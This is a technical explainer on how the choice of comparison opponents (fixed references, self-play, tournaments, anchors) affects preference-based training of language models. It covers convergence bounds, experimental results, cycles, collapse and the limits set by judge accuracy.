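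Suppose the policy now writes only responses with rewards 4 and 8. When both are compared with the policy's own responses, the reward-8 response's win probability is 0.482 higher than the reward-4 response's, regardless of how often the policy writes each. The gap is only 0.018 when they are compared with a fixed μ whose responses have reward 0. At τ = 1, raising the reward-8 response's share from 10% to 90% therefore takes 10 rounds using the policy's own responses and 249 using the fixed μ.

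The gains accumulate only if π_ref changes too. The next table shows the results of applying the exact update at τ = 1, starting from a policy that assigns equal probability to responses with rewards 0, 2, 4 and 8. Each entry is the expected reward, with the probability of the best response in brackets.

| Round | μ fixed at reward 0, π_ref moves | μ moves, π_ref fixed | Both move |
|---|---|---|---|
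| 0 | 3.50 (25%) | 3.50 (25%) | 3.50 (25%) |
| 1 | 3.94 (29%) | 4.28 (35%) | 4.28 (35%) |
| 5 | 5.01 (39%) | 4.29 (36%) | 6.93 (79%) |
| 10 | 5.56 (47%) | 4.29 (36%) | 7.89 (98%) |

When π_ref is fixed, the policy stops improving almost at once, because it can change π_ref's odds by a factor of at most e^(1/τ), whichever opponent is used. Updating π_ref each round lets these factors multiply, so the total change can exceed that limit. A developer who updates the opponent but keeps a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model may therefore see a plateau caused by the penalty rather than the comparisons.

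### A policy that no other policy beats

With a moving opponent, the optimum no longer depends on anyone's choice of μ. Munos and colleagues define the goal as the solution of

max over π, min over π′: P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the win rate of π against π′. This is a game between two players who each choose a policy. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing policy alone. Because the game treats both players alike, the equilibrium policy wins at least half its comparisons with every other policy. Munos and colleagues call the approach Nash learning from human feedback.

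If preferences follow Bradley–Terry and there is no penalty, the equilibrium policy always gives a response with the highest reward, as does the best policy against any fixed μ. The two goals can lead to different policies when preferences form a cycle. In an example from Munos and colleagues, one group of people prefers response 2 to response 1, another prefers 1 to 3, and a third prefers 3 to 2. Each group has no preference within the other two pairs.

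If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, a fitted reward ranks response 1 slightly above the other two. A policy that maximises this reward therefore always gives response 1, which loses 65% of its comparisons with response 2. The equilibrium policy gives the three responses 35%, 35% and 30% of the time. If the first group grew to just over a third of the population, the reward-maximising policy would switch entirely to response 2, while the equilibrium policy would barely change. Munos and colleagues regard the equilibrium policy as fairer to the three groups, although each user still receives only one response.

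In practice they add the usual penalty to both sides of the game, which makes the equilibrium unique. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, plays each round against a blend of the current policy and π_ref, proportional to π_t^(1−b) π_ref^b, where b is the weight on π_ref. They prove that after T rounds with suitable step sizes, the policy's distance from the equilibrium π* satisfies

KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / ( τ²(T + 1) ).

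The convergence result applies to the latest policy, whereas many older methods for solving games guarantee only that the average of all past policies converges. Averaging language models this way would mean keeping dozens of them, which would take a lot of storage. The bound is loose, since at τ = 0.1 it takes about 8,000 rounds to guarantee a divergence of 0.1.

Munos and colleagues also ran the comparison needed to test the saturation argument. They trained summarisation models with the same starting model and π_ref but different opponents, then used PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, to judge the results.

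| Opponent during training | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against the fixed-opponent policy |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model, always | 94.3% | 50% |
| The current policy | 98.3% | 78.9% |
| Blend with b = 0.125 | 98.2% | 83.7% |

Self-play's win rate against the starting model is only four percentage points higher than that of training against a fixed opponent, yet self-play wins 78.9% of direct comparisons between the two. This is close to the Bradley–Terry prediction of 78%, which follows from the 1.25 difference in log-odds between their win rates against the starting model.

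When win rates against the starting model are close to 100%, the policy with the higher rate may not be the better one. An RLHF model beat the starting model 99.0% of the time, slightly more often than the b = 0.125 policy did, but lost to that policy in 59.8% of direct comparisons. Munos and colleagues used the same settings for every Nash method, without tuning each one, and they caution against reading the results as a contest between methods. Still, a gap as large as 78.9% to 21.1% between two opponents is the most direct evidence that a fixed opponent can limit how much a policy improves.

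### Online IPO

IPO reaches the same equilibrium when its pairs come from the current policy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* introduces this version, online IPO. At each step, the policy writes two responses to a prompt, a preference model estimates how often each would win, and training applies IPO's squared error to the pair. Training computes the gradient with the responses held fixed, so it doesn't account for how changing the policy would change them.

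Expanding the square shows why this amounts to self-play. Up to a constant factor, the expected gradient of the loss is

−E[ ∇log π(y) ( w(y) − τ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ) ], with y drawn from π,

where w(y) is now the probability that y beats a response from π. The bracket is the response's win rate minus its share of the KL penalty. A policy playing against a frozen copy of itself would follow the same gradient to raise its penalised win rate. The update stops when

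π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( w(y) / τ ),

which is the offline formula with π on both sides. A policy that satisfies this equation is the best response to itself, and is therefore the Nash equilibrium of the penalised game.

For DPO, by contrast, if Bradley–Terry holds, the RLHF optimum is a stationary point whether the pairs are stored or come from the current policy. This is consistent with μ canceling from a log-odds objective. Fresh pairs can help DPO estimate large reward gaps without changing its target.

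In summarisation tests with a 770-million-parameter policy, online IPO won 60.8% of comparisons with online DPO and 79.1% with ordinary reinforcement learning. The second figure is biased in online IPO's favour, because the team first fixed the reinforcement-learning model and then chose the saved version of each other method that had the highest win rate against it. The main comparison included only online methods, so it can't show how much the fresh responses contributed. The preferences between those responses were also predictions from a model trained on 92,820 stored comparisons, rather than new judgements.

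### Repeated best-of-n

Best-of-n has a ceiling when μ writes all the candidates. Sampling again from the improved policy removes it. With a perfect judge and no ties, selecting the best of n responses multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to w_t(y)^(n−1), so a round of selection followed by exact imitation gives

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp( (n − 1) log w_t(y) ).

This is the self-play update with the logarithm of the win rate in place of w_t(y)/τ.

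Repeating the procedure compounds the improvement. A response from the policy is equivalent to the best of four from the original after one round, the best of 16 after two, and the best of 64 after three. Each round's policy beats the previous one 80% of the time, and the final policy beats the original 98.5% of the time. The three rounds take 12 samples per prompt instead of 64, but they also require training after each round.

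*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proves that this process converges to an equilibrium of a game in which each player maximises the average logarithm of its win rate. Replacing the logarithm with the plain win rate gives the game from Nash learning. Developers can add a penalty by blending each round's result with the current policy and π_ref. The best-of-n limit solves both games when there is no penalty, and when the penalty is small, the distance between the two games' solutions shrinks exponentially as the penalty weakens.

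The plain win rate is easier to estimate, so their method, WIND, uses it. Written with τ for the penalty and η for the step size, the update is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ [ π_t(y) π_ref(y)^(τη) exp( η w_t(y) ) ]^(1/(1 + τη)).

The factor of π_ref pulls the policy slightly back toward π_ref in every round. If η is no larger than τ, each round, when computed exactly, divides the divergence from the equilibrium by at least 1 + τη. At τ = η = 0.1, the upper bound on this divergence halves about every 70 rounds.

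Real training runs have far fewer rounds. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds of 20,000 prompts each, with a small preference model as the judge. WIND's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, rose from 7.99 after the first round to 8.20 after the third. Two other methods that also compare a policy with its own recent responses got slightly worse over the same rounds. SPPO fell from 8.03 to 7.91, and a version of iterated best-of-n fell from 7.86 to 7.78. The differences are small, but they show that updating the comparison responses doesn't guarantee steady improvement.

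### Opponents for a pairwise judge

Reinforcement learning with a language-model judge gives developers a wider choice of comparison responses. The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the judge has to turn comparisons into a reward for each one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for this, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, so only differences within a group affect training.

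A judge could instead score each response separately, without any opponent. This removes μ, but a form of saturation still occurs. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how, as the policy improves, its responses become similar, their scores bunch together (between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1, for instance), and the judge's random variation becomes as large as the real differences. GRPO then amplifies this noise when it divides by the standard deviation.

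Comparisons avoid the need for a consistent scale, but they require more judgments. The next table shows how many comparisons different designs need for eight responses to one prompt.

| Design | Opponents | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| RRC, anchors | Eight responses from the reference policy | 64 |
| ArenaRL, single anchor | The current policy's most likely response | 7 |
| ArenaRL, seeded knockout | That response, then others in the group | 14 |
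| Round robin | Every other response in the group | 28 |
| Tournament-GRPO, three repeats | Others in the group, by knockout | 21 |

ArenaRL judges each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the response shown first, which doubles the number of judgments. Zhang and colleagues tested several ranking designs on travel-planning tasks, where an 8-billion-parameter model has to combine map searches with a user's budget and timetable. Before reinforcement learning, the model won 16.4% of comparisons with plans from stronger commercial models. Ranking the group against a single anchor raised this to 27.8%, and a full round robin raised it to 32.9%.

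The seeded knockout reached 32.5% with half the comparisons of a round robin. It uses the anchor to rank the responses roughly, then pairs the highest with the lowest so that good responses don't eliminate each other early. A double-elimination tournament with random pairings needed as many comparisons as the seeded knockout and reached 30.2%.

In the main experiment, ArenaRL won 41.8% of comparisons on travel planning, while GRPO with responses scored separately won 16.4%, no better than before training. The gap can't be attributed to relative ranking alone, because ArenaRL's judge also received the policy's reasoning and tool use, while GRPO's judge received only the final answer.

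Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept more of the set-up equal in *Tournament-GRPO*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports and used the same judge model for every method. In each tournament, the judge sorts shuffled responses into small groups and picks winners, which earn a point and advance. Repeating the tournament with new groupings distinguishes more finely between responses.

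The best tournament configuration scored 55.09 on Deep Research Bench after two passes through the data, compared with 50.57 for a full round robin and 50.71 for the best method that scored responses separately. However, the ten tournament configurations tested, each in a single run, ranged from 46.04 to 55.09. They averaged 51.81, about one point above the best alternative. One configuration led after the first pass with 52.28 and then fell to 47.81. The same model also supplied the training rewards and judged the final reports. These results support comparing responses within a group, but they are weak evidence for any particular tournament configuration.

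### The case for keeping the opponent fixed

Wang and colleagues argue in the RRC paper for taking the anchors from a fixed reference policy instead, which keeps the reward function the same throughout training. If the anchors come from the current policy, they get stronger as the policy improves. The same response can then receive a lower reward later in training, so the training objective keeps changing.

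Their proof is less general than it looks because it includes a term for how changes in the policy alter the anchors. Training ordinarily treats sampled anchors as given, as online IPO does, so this term doesn't affect the update. GRPO also removes any fall in reward that affects the whole group equally. The remaining effects are that stronger anchors can change the sizes of the reward gaps within a group, and that rewards from different stages of training aren't comparable.

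The experiments compared fixed anchors with in-group ranking, in which a response's reward is the number of other responses in its group that it beats. The policy was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the judge was a model of the same size.

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard-v2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Model before reinforcement learning | 27.4 | 6.4 |
| Probability of beating the policy's most likely response | 35.8 | 7.8 |
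| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 |
| Wins against eight fixed anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 |
| Fixed anchors, majority of eight verdicts | 41.3 | 11.2 |

Fixed anchors did slightly better than in-group ranking here, but slightly worse on AlpacaEval with a smaller judge (35.8 compared with 36.4). Adding anchors helped up to a point, but results levelled off or declined a little at 256, perhaps because many anchors were nearly the same.

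None of these policies had moved far enough from its anchors for saturation to matter. If each model has a single quality level, a rise from 27.4% to 41.3% against a common baseline implies a win rate of about 65% against the starting model. At 65%, the win rate still rises with quality at nine-tenths of its maximum rate.

The design would run into difficulty later in training, when responses beat the anchors almost every time. Suppose every response leads all eight anchors by four points of reward, and the comparisons are independent. In 31% of groups, all eight responses would beat every anchor, and GRPO would have nothing to learn from. At a lead of eight points, this would happen in 98% of groups. In most of the remaining groups, one response would lose a single comparison by chance. GRPO would then give that response an advantage of −2.6, as large as if it were truly much worse, because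 GRPO divides the slight difference in scores by a tiny standard deviation. Taking a majority of several verdicts makes chance losses rarer, so a weak anchor would stop being informative even sooner.

A compromise is to keep the comparison responses fixed until the policy wins too often, then replace them. Rewards would be comparable within each stage, and the win rate would stay well below its maximum.

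### A card game with the same choice

Big 2 is a card game in which four players race to empty their hands. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, Patwa (2026) trained the same agent with different opponents and tested it in 1,000 games against each of three simple programs, called Random, Greedy and Smart. An agent as good as its opponents would win 25% of games.

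| Opponents during training | Random | Greedy | Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Earlier versions of the policy | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

Training against Smart gave the worst result against Smart, even though it should be the best preparation. Patwa suggests that an opponent who always plays the same way leads the agent into a narrow set of situations, and that playing older versions of the policy wastes games on mistakes the agent has already learned to exploit. Saturation is an unlikely cause because the agent was far from winning every game.

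The experiment has one important imbalance. The agent learned from all four seats in self-play but from only one against Smart, so each self-play game supplied roughly four times as many decisions to learn from. Each condition also had only one training run. With a different learning algorithm, self-play against the current policy again came first, but training against earlier versions of the policy produced a worse result against Smart than training against Smart alone (28.8% compared with 29.9%).

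### Cycles, collapse and how to prevent them

Replacing the comparison responses during training makes a run depend on its own history. In the three-group example, with groups of equal size, response 2 beats response 1 in two-thirds of comparisons, response 3 beats response 2 equally often, and response 1 beats response 3 equally often. A developer who started with a policy that always gives response 1, and replaced the policy each time a new one beat it, would be back at the original policy after three replacements.

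Chen and colleagues analyse when gradual training does something similar. In their model, a share λ of the comparison responses comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed source. The reference for the penalty is proportional to π_t^α π_ref^(1−α), so it never changes when α = 0 and is always the latest policy when α = 1. Each round applies IPO's exact update.

Take three responses in a cycle, each beating the next with probability ½ + a. Equal probabilities are a fixed point of training, but they are unstable if

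α² + a²λ² / (3τ²) > 1.

The policy then circles this point without settling. When a = 1/6, as in the example, and all responses come from the current policy, a fixed reference prevents this circling if τ is above about 0.096. At α = 0.9, τ must be above 0.22. At α = 1, no penalty is strong enough, because the penalty only discourages large steps and doesn't bring the policy back.

A second theorem guarantees stability for any preferences. Training converges to a single policy from every starting point if

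α + (λ / 2τ) N < 1,

where N is the most by which the table of preference probabilities, after subtracting ½ from each entry, can stretch a vector. For the same cycle, N is 0.29, so τ above 0.144 is enough when α = 0 and λ = 1. Halving the share of current responses halves the required τ. Developers can therefore stabilise training by strengthening the penalty, mixing in older responses, or keeping the reference closer to the original model.

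Each of these remedies also slows a policy that is improving correctly. Chen and colleagues prove that when preferences are strongly transitive, so that the responses have a consistent order, α = 1 drives the policy towards always giving the top response. For smaller α, the policy gets arbitrarily close to this when λ / (τ(1 − α)) is large enough. They call this collapse, because the policy loses its variety. The same process raised the expected reward from 3.50 to 7.89 in the earlier table. Whether it is an improvement or a failure depends on how closely the judge's favourite matches the best response and how much users value variety.

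Chen and colleagues simulated 3,000 rounds on each of their preference tables from HelpSteer. On the cyclic tables, larger values of α or λ/τ produced stronger oscillations on average, though results varied widely between tables. On the strongly transitive tables, larger values almost eliminated variety. The simulations update four probabilities exactly, and real developers train for only a few rounds, so the results help identify risky settings but don't predict how soon problems would appear.

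### What relative scores can't show

In a round robin, the average win rate within a group is always ½, because every win for one response is a loss for another. ArenaRL replaces wins with ranks, which run from 0 to 1 in equal steps for every group. A group of eight poor responses and a group of eight excellent ones therefore receive the same set of rewards. For this reason, Yang and colleagues use a separate benchmark, rather than the tournament reward, to decide whether training has converged.

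Comparisons with a fixed policy show progress until the win rate saturates. A developer can keep measuring progress after that by periodically saving a version of the policy and testing each version against the one before. Under the Bradley–Terry model, three successive win rates of 75% add up to a lead of 3.3 points of reward, equivalent to beating the first version 96% of the time. If preferences are cyclic, this sum can rise steadily while the policy keeps returning to earlier behavior. Occasional direct comparisons with much older versions are a useful check for this.

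If eight responses are equally good, ranking also still places one first and another last, and GRPO treats that difference as real. Grouping responses of similar quality keeps the win rate near 50%, but it also gives the judge the hardest comparisons.

### The judge as the new limit

Suppose a judge can't tell a reward-8 response from a reward-4 one and treats both as having reward 4. The two then have the same win probability against every opponent, so no choice of μ changes their relative odds. With both μ and π_ref moving, the policy in the earlier example would stop producing the two worst responses and split its probability equally between the other two, so its expected reward would stop at 6. More comparisons from this judge wouldn't help, whereas with a capable judge the two win probabilities differ by 0.018 even against a weak fixed opponent, which more comparisons can eventually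 detect.

Moving π_ref also lets small errors from a biased judge accumulate. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good responses 55% of the time. Against any mixture of the two, the longer response's win probability is then 0.05 higher than the shorter one's. At τ = 0.1, one round of training multiplies the policy's odds of producing the longer response by 1.65, and ten rounds multiply them by 148 if π_ref moves to the new policy after each round.

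Yang and colleagues' analysis of WIND includes the judge's error in its guarantee. If the judge's probabilities are wrong by at most δ, the bound on the policy's divergence from the true equilibrium contains a term of 2δ/τ. More rounds and more samples shrink the other terms but not this one. With δ = 0.05 and τ = 0.1, this term equals 1. A weaker penalty (a smaller τ) allows the policy to improve further but also makes it more vulnerable to the judge's mistakes.

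Developers therefore have to improve the judge along with the policy. Munos and colleagues argue that this is easier with a model that compares two responses than with one that scores each separately. When preferences don't fit Bradley–Terry, the best-fitting reward depends on which responses were in the data, so developers have to refit it as the policy changes. The probability that people prefer one given response to another doesn't depend on how the pair was chosen, so old comparisons remain valid and developers can add new ones.

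That holds for a perfectly fitted model with unlimited data. With limited data, a preference model is most accurate on responses like those it learned from, and a policy that keeps improving soon produces responses unlike them. Replacing the comparison responses then changes which responses the judge compares, but people or a more capable judge must provide new judgments to establish which are better.
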